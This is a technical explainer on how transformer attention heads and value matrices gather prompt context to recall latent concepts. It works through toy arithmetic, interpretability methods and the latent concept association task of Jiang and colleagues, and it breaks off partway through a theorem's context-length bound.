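# How attention mechanisms in transformers connect prompt context to latent concepts

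## How a transformer turns a prompt into a next token

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Given "The capital of France is", a capable model gives "Paris" most of the probability. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks built around attention, an operation that brings information from earlier words to the position where the model makes its prediction. "Paris" is not in the prompt, and no word there resembles it, so attention cannot supply the answer by copying an earlier word, as it can for some prompts. In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) use this example to point out that "capital" and "France" each carry part of the information about the answer, though neither corresponds to "Paris". They propose that the resemblance lies in latent concepts,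 hidden attributes such as being a capital or being French, and that attention gathers the words that share such attributes with the answer. Judging this proposal requires knowing what attention computes and what the rest of the network does with the result.

### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. We treat each of the five words in the prompt "The capital of France is" as one token. The embedding matrix $W_E$ holds one vector, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the vectors for these five. At this stage, the vector for "France" is the same in every sentence.

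From there on, each position has a running vector of its own, the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus everything that the layers have added so far. A standard layer does this twice, once with an attention module and once with a feed-forward network, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,

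$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_0$ holds the embeddings and $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. (The equations omit layer normalization, a rescaling step that analysts mostly fold into the neighbouring weights.)

The prediction comes from the stream at the last position, which belongs to "is". That stream starts with the embedding of "is" and, in some designs, a signal for its place in the sequence. Without attention, the model could only predict the next word from "is" alone. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with zero layers can at best reproduce the statistics of word pairs. Adding MLPs would not bring in the earlier words, since MLPs act on each position separately. Information from "capital" and "France" can reach the last position only through attention.

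### One attention head, step by step

An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with four matrices of its own. At position $i$ a head computes

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\left(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O W_V \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j .$$

The vector $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. An attention head multiplies the vector at the current position $i$ by $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and the vector at each position up to and including $i$ by $W_K$ to get keys, $k_j = W_K x_j$. Each position's score is the dot product of its key with the query, divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in the query. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives positive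 weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the vectors $x_j$, multiplies the average by the value matrix $W_V$ and then the output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

An invented example shows the arithmetic for three tokens, leaving out "The" and "of". Queries and keys have four entries, so the divisor is 2. The token "is" produces the query (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, 1, 0, 0) for "capital", (1, 1, 1, 1) for "France" and (1, −1, 0, 0) for "is". The dot products are 2, 4 and 0, and dividing them by 2 gives scores of 1, 2 and 0. The exponentials of the scores are 2.72, 7.39 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives weights of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09.

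Because $W_V$ and $W_O$ are linear, the result is the same whether the head averages before or after transforming, so we can follow each token's contribution separately. The city columns below show how much each token would raise the scores of three candidate continuations if it received all the attention weight.

| Token read | Score | Weight | Paris | Rome | Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
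| France | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| is | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum (logit) | | | 2.49 | 0.49 | 2.00 |
| Probability after softmax | | | 57% | 8% | 35% |

The scores in the fourth row are logits. In a real model, a final matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, turns the final residual stream into one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a second softmax turns those logits into probabilities. The toy example includes only one head and three cities, but it reproduces the puzzle. Paris ties with Rome on "capital" alone and with Lyon on "France" alone, and it leads only when the two contributions are added.

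Training compares the probabilities with the token that came next in some text. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the text continued with "Paris", the loss is $-\ln 0.57 \approx 0.56$. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change with each weight in the network, including those in the query, key and value matrices, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

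### Which tokens to read, and what to write

In the formula, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only inside the attention weights, so they determine which tokens the head attends to. $W_V$ and $W_O$ appear only outside the attention weights and determine what the head outputs from those tokens. In the toy case, a different key matrix could move all the weight to "capital" and leave Paris tied with Rome. With the attention weights unchanged, a different value matrix could make attention to "France" raise the score of "French" or "wine" instead.

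Elhage and colleagues defend this separation with a thought experiment. They imagine running a model made only of attention layers, then running it again with its attention weights frozen at their values from the first run. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. If the model has only one attention layer, each head reduces to a table of what they call skip-trigrams. Each skip-trigram consists of a token the head reads, the current token, and a next token that becomes more likely. For example, "France … is → Paris" would be one entry.

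In this format, a head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the attention weight does not depend on the next token and the vector the head writes does not depend on the current token. A head with the entry "France … is → Paris" would likewise raise "Paris" after "The president of France is", and something else in the prompt has to outweigh it.

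### What the MLP layers add

An MLP applies the same transformation at every position:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2 .$$

The rows of $W_1$ act as pattern detectors. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ suppresses the detectors that do not match (the common choice, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero), and $W_2$ adds a stored vector for each one that does. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this as retrieval from a memory of keys and values. According to *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), what attention holds about a prompt disappears when the run ends, while an MLP keeps what it learned in training. Barez and colleagues describe the usual division of labour, in which attention moves and combines information across positions,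 and MLPs transform it and often supply the facts.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tested that division on 225 prompts about capitals, made by filling 15 templates with 15 country names. They used GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Two heads, in the layers numbered 9 and 10, attended mainly to the country name and carried it to the last position. For a prompt about France, they mostly delivered "France" rather than "Paris". The capital overtook the country only after the MLP of layer 10 added its output.

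To see how, Lv and colleagues modelled the MLP's output as a mixture of the heads' outputs plus a constant vector. Within the plane spanned by the output directions for country and capital, the constant pointed from country towards capital with a cosine similarity of 0.946. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random direction in a plane comes that close about one time in ten, and the MLP's whole output reached only 0.361. The change of lead at that exact point in the network is better evidence. The roles of the heads and the MLP also overlap, because the layer-9 head's value and output matrices already turned some country names into capitals, even when the input was the bare embedding.

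Much of the theory nevertheless leaves out MLPs because attention is easier to analyse. Elhage and colleagues call the omission a major weakness of their work. Jiang and colleagues study one attention layer with no MLP, residual connections or normalization. In that network, the value matrix alone maps the gathered context to an answer, acting as an associative memory (a matrix that stores input-output pairs). In GPT-2 small, an MLP seems to do much of this mapping, so a theorem about the value matrix does not carry over unchanged to a full model.

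### In-context learning and induction heads

In in-context learning, a model uses information in the prompt to make predictions without any change to its weights. Researchers measure this in two ways. One is few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model answers correctly after seeing worked examples in a prompt such as "Italy: Rome, Japan: Tokyo, France:". The other is how much the model's loss drops as a text goes on. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th.

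Their candidate mechanism is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern by raising the logit of B after the sequence A B … A. Suppose a document has already stated "The capital of France is Paris" and now repeats "The capital of France is". A head in an earlier layer has copied information about the previous token into each position, so the position of "Paris" contains information about "is". At the second "is", the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to "Paris" and raises its logit. Olsson and colleagues define these heads by two properties on repeated sequences of random tokens, prefix matching (attending to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one) and copying (raising the logit of the attended token). *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes a method for finding the training examples that build such heads. The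 method did worse when its score covered only prefix matching.

Literal copying cannot answer the bare prompt about France, because it can only repeat tokens from the context, and "Paris" is not there. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves by construction that a looser version of copying is possible, in which a two-layer induction circuit with moderate attention weights blends evidence from partial matches of the context instead of counting only exact matches. Olsson and colleagues conjectured that this sort of fuzzy matching accounts for most in-context learning. Their evidence was causal for small models and correlational for large ones.

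Evidence from few-shot learning counts against that conjecture. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed heads from 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads but keeping the top function vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Induction heads mattered more for the drop in loss from earlier to later tokens in a text, at least in models above 345 million parameters. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found that models which duplicate layers during training, or apply the same layers repeatedly, rely more on induction heads by both measures.

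### Ablation and activation patching

All these claims about what a head does rest on interventions. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over a dataset. If "Paris" is then no longer the top prediction, the component was necessary. The average is the safer replacement, since zeros may give later layers inputs that never occur in normal use. It also helps to compare the effect with that of ablating other components, because a large effect alone is not decisive. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that zeroing the strongest induction head in a 70-million-parameter model changed a score for in-context copying by 1.41, while zeroing the MLP in the same layer changed it by 2.16.

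Activation patching is more selective. Following Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), *How to use and interpret activation patching*, one runs the model on "The capital of Italy is" and saves the internal activations, then runs it on "The capital of France is" while overwriting one activation with the saved copy. If the logits shift from "Paris" towards "Rome", that activation carried information about the country. Lv and colleagues found their two heads with a variant that used the average activation over all their country prompts as the replacement.

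Patching a wrong activation into a correct run tests whether a component is necessary, while patching a correct activation into a wrong run tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can disagree. If the answer needs one head that supplies "capital" and another that supplies "France", breaking either head ruins the answer, but repairing only one in a run where both are wrong restores nothing. If two heads both supply "France", repairing either one may be enough, while breaking one may have no effect. Real models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components made up for about 70% of what an ablation had removed, so a component with a small measured effect can still play a large role.

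Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping France for Italy locates the components that handle the country, but it can't locate the components that handle "capital", because that word is the same in both runs. Finding them requires another pair of prompts, with "The currency of France is" as the source.

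## What a latent concept is, and the task of recovering one

A latent concept is a hidden variable that isn't stated in the prompt, but whose value makes some tokens likely to appear together with a given continuation. This definition is loose, and researchers have used the term for several different things. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) counts any latent information that helps in-context learning as a concept. The looseness matters because a theorem about one kind of concept need not hold for another.

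### Four uses of the term

One prompt can show how the main uses of the term "latent concept" differ. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-line prompt: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) gives "Polish" the highest probability.

In the theory that Xie and colleagues built around this example, a single concept, θ, applies to a whole document and is drawn at random before the text is generated. A hidden Markov model then produces the text by moving between hidden states and emitting a token at each step, with θ setting the probabilities of the moves. A short Wikipedia biography typically goes from name to nationality to occupation. The concept is that pattern, and "nationality" is one of the hidden states.

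A topic is a group of words that tend to appear in the same texts. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) uses a simple version in which each word belongs to exactly one topic and all topics have the same number of words. Each document has a few randomly chosen topics, and each of its words is drawn at random from one of them. In the paper's examples from Wikipedia, "frog", "toad" and "lizard" share one topic, and "Mozart", "Beethoven" and "Schubert" share another.

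Jiang and colleagues attach concepts to single tokens. Each concept is a yes-or-no attribute, such as being French, and each token has a value for every attribute. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) uses more general variables, which can take any finite number of values, as concepts like tense or topic would require.

Finally, a concept can be the task that a set of examples implies. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, write the output as $Y = f(X, \theta, \epsilon)$, where $X$ is the input, $\epsilon$ is noise and each task has its own θ. If the examples pair film reviews with "Positive" or "Negative", θ is whatever turns a review into a label. It also covers the format of the examples. (They call θ a "topic/concept variable", so the vocabulary is little help in telling these uses apart.)

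| Use | What has the concept | Concept in the Curie prompt | What it implies about the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document variable | A whole text | The pattern of a biography | A nationality is due |
| Topic | A group of words | Nationalities, perhaps also scientists | "German" is as likely as "Polish" |
| Binary attribute | Each token | Being Polish, being a nationality | "Polish" has both attributes |
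| Task | A mapping from inputs to outputs | From a person to a nationality | The nationality of the last person named |

The document variable and the task both imply a nationality here, but they imply different text after it. A biography would go on to Curie's occupation, while the prompt would go on to another name. Each determines only what kind of word comes next, so the fact that Curie was Polish has to come from another part of the model. When the concepts are binary attributes, that fact is itself one of them.

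The literature also uses the term in ways beyond these four. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), one example prompt is "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," and the correct continuation is "Ottawa". The latent concept is the unnamed country that links each city to its capital. It changes from Australia to France to Canada within the prompt, while the task stays the same. The paper also applies the term to a number, such as the 4 in a series of examples that all add 4 to their input. Because the term has these different meanings, evidence that a model has worked out the task in a prompt is not evidence that it compares tokens by their attributes.

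### The latent concept association task

To study binary attributes in isolation, Jiang and colleagues designed a prediction problem with a known right answer, which they call latent concept association. Each token is a string of $m$ zeros and ones, one for each attribute, or concept. Every such string is a token, so the vocabulary has $V = 2^m$ tokens. The Hamming distance $D_H$ between two tokens is the number of concepts on which they differ.

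A context of $L$ tokens comes about in three steps:

1. Pick a target $z^*$ uniformly at random from all $2^m$ strings. This is the answer.
2. Draw the first $L-1$ context tokens, each independently of the others, from $p(z \mid z^*)$.
3. Draw the last context token from $\pi(z \mid z^*)$.

The two distributions are

$$p(z \mid z^*) = \omega\,\pi(z \mid z^*) + (1-\omega)\,\mathrm{Unif}(\mathcal{Z}), \qquad \pi(z \mid z^*) \propto \begin{cases} e^{-D_H(z,\,z^*)/\beta} & z \in \mathcal{N}(z^*) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

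Here $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of all strings, and $\mathcal{N}(z^*)$ is the set of tokens other than the target that can serve as clues to it. This set usually includes all the other tokens, but Jiang and colleagues restrict it in some experiments, for instance to those that agree with the target on the first attribute.

The informative distribution $\pi$ favours tokens that share many attributes with the target. The temperature β controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. Raising β spreads the probability from the nearest tokens until it is almost even over all possible clues. A share ω of the draws comes from $\pi$, and the rest are noise, uniform over the whole vocabulary. Unless they state otherwise, Jiang and colleagues set ω to 0.5, β to 1 and $L$ to 256, so about half of a typical context is unrelated to the answer.

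The last token is always informative because it supplies the attention query, and a query built from a noise token could not give more weight to the relevant tokens. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss only at the last position, and a prediction is correct if the target has the highest logit.

Individual clues are weaker than they may appear from the formula. With $m = 8$, one of the sizes Jiang and colleagues tested, a target has 8 tokens at distance 1, 28 at distance 2 and 56 at distance 3. The larger counts at distances 2 and 3 partly offset the lower probability of each token. At β = 1, about 74% of informative tokens disagree with the target on two or more attributes, and the average distance is 2.3. A noise token disagrees on 4 of the 8 attributes on average, which is no better than chance.

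### The smallest case

With three attributes there are only eight tokens, few enough to list. Take β = 1, no noise (ω = 1), every token but the target as a possible clue, and 000 as the target. A token at distance 1 has weight $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$, a token at distance 2 has weight $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, and 111, at distance 3, has weight $e^{-3} \approx 0.050$. The weights add up to

$$3(0.368) + 3(0.135) + 0.050 \approx 1.559,$$

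and dividing each weight by this sum gives the probabilities.

| Tokens | Distance from 000 | Probability of each | Probability of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001, 010, 100 | 1 | 0.236 | 0.708 |
| 011, 101, 110 | 2 | 0.087 | 0.260 |
| 111 | 3 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

Lowering β to 0.5 would raise the probability of each nearest token from 0.236 to 0.292. At a very high β, the probability of each of the seven clues would approach about 0.143, and the context would contain almost no information except which token was missing.

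Suppose the context consists of 001, 010 and 100. With 001 alone, the answers 000, 011 and 101 are tied, because each is one step away from it. The other two tokens break the tie. The target 000 is at distance 1 from all three tokens, a total of 3, while 011 is at distances 1, 1 and 3, a total of 5. The totals for 101 and 110 are also 5, and the total for 111 is 6. Since the probability of the context falls exponentially with the total distance, 000 is the best answer. The words "capital" and "France" together single out "Paris" in the same way.

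The remaining candidates are the three context tokens. Each has a total distance of only 4, which would put them in second place, but the task rules them out because, without noise, a target never appears in its own context. In ordinary text, by contrast, a word that has appeared once is often more likely to appear again. With eight tokens and a long context, it would be possible to find the target by checking which token is missing. This doesn't work with 256 tokens and a context of 256, because many other tokens are missing too.

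Noise changes the rule slightly, because the uniform distribution covers the whole vocabulary, including the target. At ω = 0.5 in the eight-token case, the target, 000, appears at each position before the last with probability 0.063. With eight attributes and 256 context tokens, the target appears at least once in about 39% of contexts. It is still the least likely token at any position. In the eight-token case, its opposite, 111, has a probability of 0.078, and each nearest neighbour has a probability of 0.180.

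### Why copying and classical associative memory fall short

An induction head can't solve this task by copying a token from the context. Without noise the copied token is always wrong, and with noise the most frequent token is still a poor guess, because the target token appears least often on average.

Classical associative memory comes closer. An autoassociative memory stores a set of patterns and, given a damaged or partial version of one, returns the nearest stored pattern. A heteroassociative memory also maps that pattern to a different output, such as a face to a name. Earlier work linked attention to both kinds by treating the context as the set of stored patterns, from which attention picks the one closest to the query. Jiang and colleagues point out that recalling "Paris" does not fit this scheme, because the answer depends on a combination of tokens.

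The eight-token case shows why the extra mapping step isn't enough. Suppose attention picks out 001 and a fixed table maps it to 000. That works for the context above, but 001 is just as likely to appear when the target is 011 or 101, and then the same table gives the wrong answer. No fixed table can reliably identify the target from a single token, so the network has to pool several tokens before applying the mapping.

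There is some evidence that hidden similarity also matters in real language models. Jiang and colleagues took questions whose answers were languages and added a sentence before each one to push the model towards a wrong language. The sentence named the associated country rather than the language, such as "France" for "French". The wrong language still became more likely to score higher than the right one. Copying could not have produced this, because the added sentence did not contain the wrong answer.

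### Hard cases for the definition

In this task, the tokens before the last are independent draws, so rearranging them changes neither the probability of the context nor the answer. In English, though, "The teacher of Plato was" leads to Socrates, and "Plato was the teacher of" leads to Aristotle. In the task, these two prompts would differ only in which word comes last.

Negation fails for a similar reason. The word "not" would only add another string of attributes to the pool, so it could not reverse the effect of the word after it. Jiang and colleagues defend leaving out the sequence by pointing to their experiments on real models, in which a sentence that denies a wrong answer can make the model choose it. They also found that a version of Google's Gemma with extra training to follow instructions could handle "not" to some extent, so the defence is strongest for the weaker models they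 tested. Jiang's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Geometric and Algebraic Structures in Foundation Model Representations*, keeps the simplification.

The task also handles words with several meanings poorly. "Capital" can mean a seat of government, a sum of money or an upper-case letter, but the task gives each token one fixed string. That string must either represent one meaning or combine the attributes of all three, and if it combines them, "capital" also counts as a clue to "money" in a question about France. Full transformers can avoid this problem because early layers can add information from neighbouring words to the stream at "capital" before a later head reads it, but a network with one attention layer has no earlier layer to do this.

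The assumption of one token for every combination of concepts is probably the least realistic. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could cover at most 15 yes-or-no attributes, far too few to describe what words mean. Real vocabularies also have synonyms, which share nearly all their attributes, and lack words for many combinations. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the one-to-one match for reasons like these. Different mixtures of feeling can lead to the same sentence, such as "This is amazing!", and some concepts, such as a speaker's intention, may never show in the text. They measure this ambiguity by ε, which is one minus the probability of the most likely combination of concepts given the text and its next token. In latent concept association, ε is zero by construction because the target token reveals every attribute. Allowing ε to be larger than zero makes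 the model of language more realistic, but their theorem then guarantees only approximate recovery of the concepts.

A prompt can also leave a concept unspecified. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" could continue with "king" or "queen" because the prompt doesn't indicate the ruler's gender. Another chapter of Jiang's dissertation models this case with a probability for the missing attribute. Latent concept association instead fixes one target for each context and counts every other answer as an error.

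The last case is a real mistake by GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a question from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions with tempting wrong answers. The question describes an American rock singer and guitarist, the son of an actor, and asks for the surname that goes with "Elvis". The answer is Perkins, whose father was the actor Anthony Perkins, but GPT-4 chose "Presley". OpenAI attributed the error to a missed detail, since Presley's father was not an actor. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the information about music distracted the model, much as misleading context does in their own experiments.

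The task alone does not predict this error. The words about singing, albums and touring describe both men, so if every attribute counts equally, they favour neither, and only "son of an actor" separates the two, in favour of Perkins. Explaining "Presley" requires an assumption that is not part of the task. Words about rock music could be more strongly associated with Presley than with Perkins, which would support the idea of distraction. Or Presley could be more likely from the start because he is so much more famous, whereas the task makes all targets equally likely.

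*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) reports a similar mistake by another model. Asked about a conservative politician of Polish and Danzig German ancestry whose first name was Donald, the model answered "Donald Trump" instead of Donald Tusk. This fits either explanation, since Trump is more famous and also matches "conservative" and "pro-business" well. The Elvis question alone is also weak evidence, because three of its four answer options named Presley and a random guess would usually have been wrong. A better test would remove the words about music and keep "son of an actor". If the model still chose Presley, the words about music could not have distracted it.

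## How the value matrix maps gathered context to an output

In latent concept association, a value matrix can identify the target from many context tokens, even though no fixed table can identify it from one. Applying the matrix to a sum of inputs gives the sum of their individual outputs, so the contributions accumulate on the answer the tokens share. Jiang and colleagues construct such a matrix by hand, prove that it solves the task when the context is long enough, and compare it with the matrices that training produces.

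### A memory made of outer products

The outer product $v u^\top$ of two vectors is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $v_i u_j$. Multiplying it by an input $q$ gives $v\,(u^\top q)$, which is $v$ scaled by the dot product of $u$ and $q$. If $u$ has length one, the input $u$ returns exactly $v$, and an input at right angles to $u$ returns zero. A sum of outer products stores several pairs in one matrix:

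$$W = \sum_i v_i u_i^\top .$$

Suppose the matrix has to link France to Paris and Italy to Rome. Let the input vectors be $u_{\text{France}} = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$ and $u_{\text{Italy}} = \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1)$, and the output vectors $v_{\text{Paris}} = (1,0)$ and $v_{\text{Rome}} = (0,1)$. The sum of the two outer products is

$$W = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

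Multiplying $W$ by the vector for France gives (1, 0), which is Paris, and multiplying it by the vector for Italy gives (0, 1), which is Rome. The memory also tolerates errors in its input. Setting the last entry of the France vector to zero changes the output to (0.75, 0.25), which is still much closer to Paris than to Rome.

Recall is exact here because the two input vectors are orthonormal, meaning each has length one and their dot product is zero. Zhong and colleagues split the output for a stored input $u_i$ into a signal, $v_i(u_i^\top u_i)$, and a noise term, $\sum_{j\neq i} v_j (u_j^\top u_i)$, which is a weighted sum of the other stored outputs. The noise term is zero when the inputs are orthonormal.

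The idea is much older than transformers. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces it to the correlation matrix memories that Kohonen described in 1972.

### From one input per output to many

In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues used this kind of memory to explain what the weight matrices of a small transformer store. They give each input-output pair its own weight $\alpha_{ij}$, so $W = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top$. The score of output $j$ for input $i$, $v_j^\top W u_i$, is then approximately $\alpha_{ij}$. It is not exact because they use random embeddings, which are nearly but not exactly orthogonal when they have many entries. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) defines an associative memory as the same weighted sum.

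Bietti and colleagues also show why training should produce such a matrix. When the embeddings are fixed and the loss is cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to $W$ is itself a weighted sum of outer products of output and input embeddings. Each pair's weight is the difference between the predicted and true probabilities. Gradient descent therefore strengthens the pairs the model underestimates and weakens those it overestimates.

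Each memory in their model links one input to one output. In their account of the induction head, the output matrix holds one outer product for each token in the vocabulary. When attention delivers the vector for "Paris", the matrix raises the score for "Paris". They test such a matrix by measuring the share of stored pairs for which the right output gets the highest score. The output matrix could learn its pairs even while attention was still spread almost evenly over the context, although predictions were poor then.

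One-to-one storage does not suit latent concept association, where several different tokens point to the same answer. Jiang and colleagues replace the single input in each outer product with a sum of inputs. Let $W_E(t)$ be the embedding of token $t$, and let $\mathcal{N}_1(t)$ be its neighbours, the tokens that differ from $t$ in exactly one attribute. Their value matrix is

$$W_V = \sum_{t} W_E(t)\Big(\sum_{t' \in \mathcal{N}_1(t)} W_E(t')\Big)^{\!\top}.$$

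With orthonormal embeddings, the value matrix maps each context token's vector to the sum of its neighbours' vectors. In the eight-token vocabulary, 001 raises the scores of 000, 011 and 101 by the same amount. If the context consists of 001, 010 and 100, then 000 gains from all three tokens, while 011, 101 and 110 gain from two each and the other four gain nothing.

Bietti and colleagues point out that no linear memory can give a pair of inputs an output unrelated to the outputs for the individual inputs, since $W(u_i + u_j) = Wu_i + Wu_j$. Jiang and colleagues' matrix has the same limit, but it works because the right answer is always a token that the separate clues already support.

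Many facts have this form, but not all. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) studies a task in which a subject and a relation together determine an answer, and assumes that no answer belongs to two relations. Under that assumption, adding scores is enough to identify the answer, just as "France" and "capital" together give "Paris" the highest score in the toy example of one attention head.

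Without the assumption, addition can fail. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and worked in Paris. If another scientist was born in Paris and worked in Warsaw, replacing "born" with "worked" has to change the answer from Warsaw to Paris for Curie, but from Paris to Warsaw for the other scientist. If the attention weights stay the same, the replacement changes the two cities' scores in a linear memory by the same amounts for both scientists, so no linear memory gets all four answers right. Bietti and colleagues suggest nonlinear memories such as MLPs for mappings of this kind. This is one reason to expect MLPs in a full model to do part of the mapping, as they seem to in GPT-2 small.

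### The theorem and its premises

Jiang and colleagues place their matrix in a network with a single attention head. For a context of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_L$, the logit of token $t$ is

$$f_t(x) = W_E(t)^\top\, W_V \sum_{l=1}^{L} a_l\, W_E(t_l),$$

where $a_l$ is the attention that the last position pays to position $l$. Here the single matrix $W_V$ takes the place of the product $W_O W_V$ in a standard head. The same embeddings represent the context tokens and score the answers, an arrangement called weight tying, which Google's Gemma models also use.

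Their Theorem 1 assumes that the task has at least three attributes and no noise, and that every token except the target can be a clue. Under these assumptions, for any error rate above zero, some network of this form achieves a lower one once the context is long enough. The proof sets all the weights by hand, so it shows that a solution exists but not whether training would find it.

Orthonormal embeddings keep the tokens from interfering with one another. They reduce the logit of $t$ to a simple quantity, the total attention on the neighbours of $t$. They also require at least as many embedding dimensions as tokens, which real language models do not have. (The theorem is worded in terms of the rows of $W_E$, but the embeddings are its columns, and the proof needs the columns to be orthonormal.)

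Setting $W_K$ and $W_Q$ to zero makes attention uniform. Every attention score is then zero, so softmax gives each of the $L$ positions a weight of $1/L$. The head's output depends only on what fraction of the context each token makes up, and the logit of $t$ becomes the fraction of the context that consists of neighbours of $t$.

A long context is necessary because those fractions vary by chance. As $L$ grows, they approach the probabilities in the task's distribution, and the theorem then holds if the target has the most probable set of neighbours. At least three attributes are needed because, with two, the tokens 00 and 11 have the same neighbours, 01 and 10, so their logits are equal in every context.

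Assuming no noise shortens the proof, but the construction does not depend on it. Noise tokens are uniform over the vocabulary, and every token has $m$ neighbours, so noise adds the same expected amount, $(1-\omega)m/V$, to every logit. It also shrinks the expected gaps between logits by a factor of $\omega$. The order of the answers stays the same, but the network needs a longer context to tell them apart.

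The experiments relax every one of these conditions, as the table shows.

| Part of the set-up | Theorem 1 | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Fixed and orthonormal | Trained, usually with 256 dimensions |
| Attention | Uniform | Trained |
| Noise | None (ω = 1) | About half the tokens (ω = 0.5) |
| Context length | As long as the proof needs | 64, 128 or 256 tokens in most runs |
| Value matrix | Set by the formula | Trained, except in the comparisons below |

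### The logits in the eight-token case

The eight-token case is the smallest that the theorem covers. In a long context with 000 as the target and β = 1, each token's share is close to the probability worked out earlier (0.236 at distance 1, 0.087 at distance 2 and 0.032 at distance 3). Each candidate's logit is the sum of its neighbours' shares.

| Candidate | Distance from target | Its neighbours | Logit |
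|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 001, 010, 100 | 3(0.236) ≈ 0.708 |
| 011 (also 101, 110) | 2 | 001, 010, 111 | 2(0.236) + 0.032 ≈ 0.504 |
| 111 | 3 | 011, 101, 110 | 3(0.087) ≈ 0.260 |
| 001 (also 010, 100) | 1 | 000, 011, 101 | 0 + 2(0.087) ≈ 0.174 |

The target scores highest, by 0.204. Tokens that differ from it in two attributes come next, and those that differ in only one score lowest. This is because a token's logit depends on its neighbours, the tokens one attribute away, and not on the token itself. The target, 000, shares two neighbours with 011, and both of them (001 and 010) are frequent in the context. The target shares none with 001, because changing one attribute of each can never produce the same string. One of 001's neighbours is the target, which never appears in its own context.

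The low scores at distance 1 keep the network from choosing the most frequent context token, which is always the wrong output when there is no noise. The value matrix moves each token's contribution from the token itself to its neighbours.

This ranking depends on the number of attributes, $m$. A candidate at distance 2 has two neighbours at distance 1 from the target and $m-2$ at distance 3, while a candidate at distance 1 has $m-1$ neighbours at distance 2. Each token at distance 2 is rare, but the number of these tokens grows with $m$. At β = 1, the closest rivals are the tokens at distance 2 for up to nine attributes, and the tokens at distance 1 for ten or more. Jiang and colleagues' experiments on the value matrix use five to eight attributes.

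### How long the context has to be

The full version of the theorem gives a length that guarantees an error rate of at most ε:

$$L > \max\left\{\frac{100\,m^2\ln(3/\varepsilon)}{g^2},\; \frac{80\,m^2\,|\mathcal{N}(y)|}{g^2}\right\}, \qquad g = e^{-1/\beta} - e^{-2/\beta},$$

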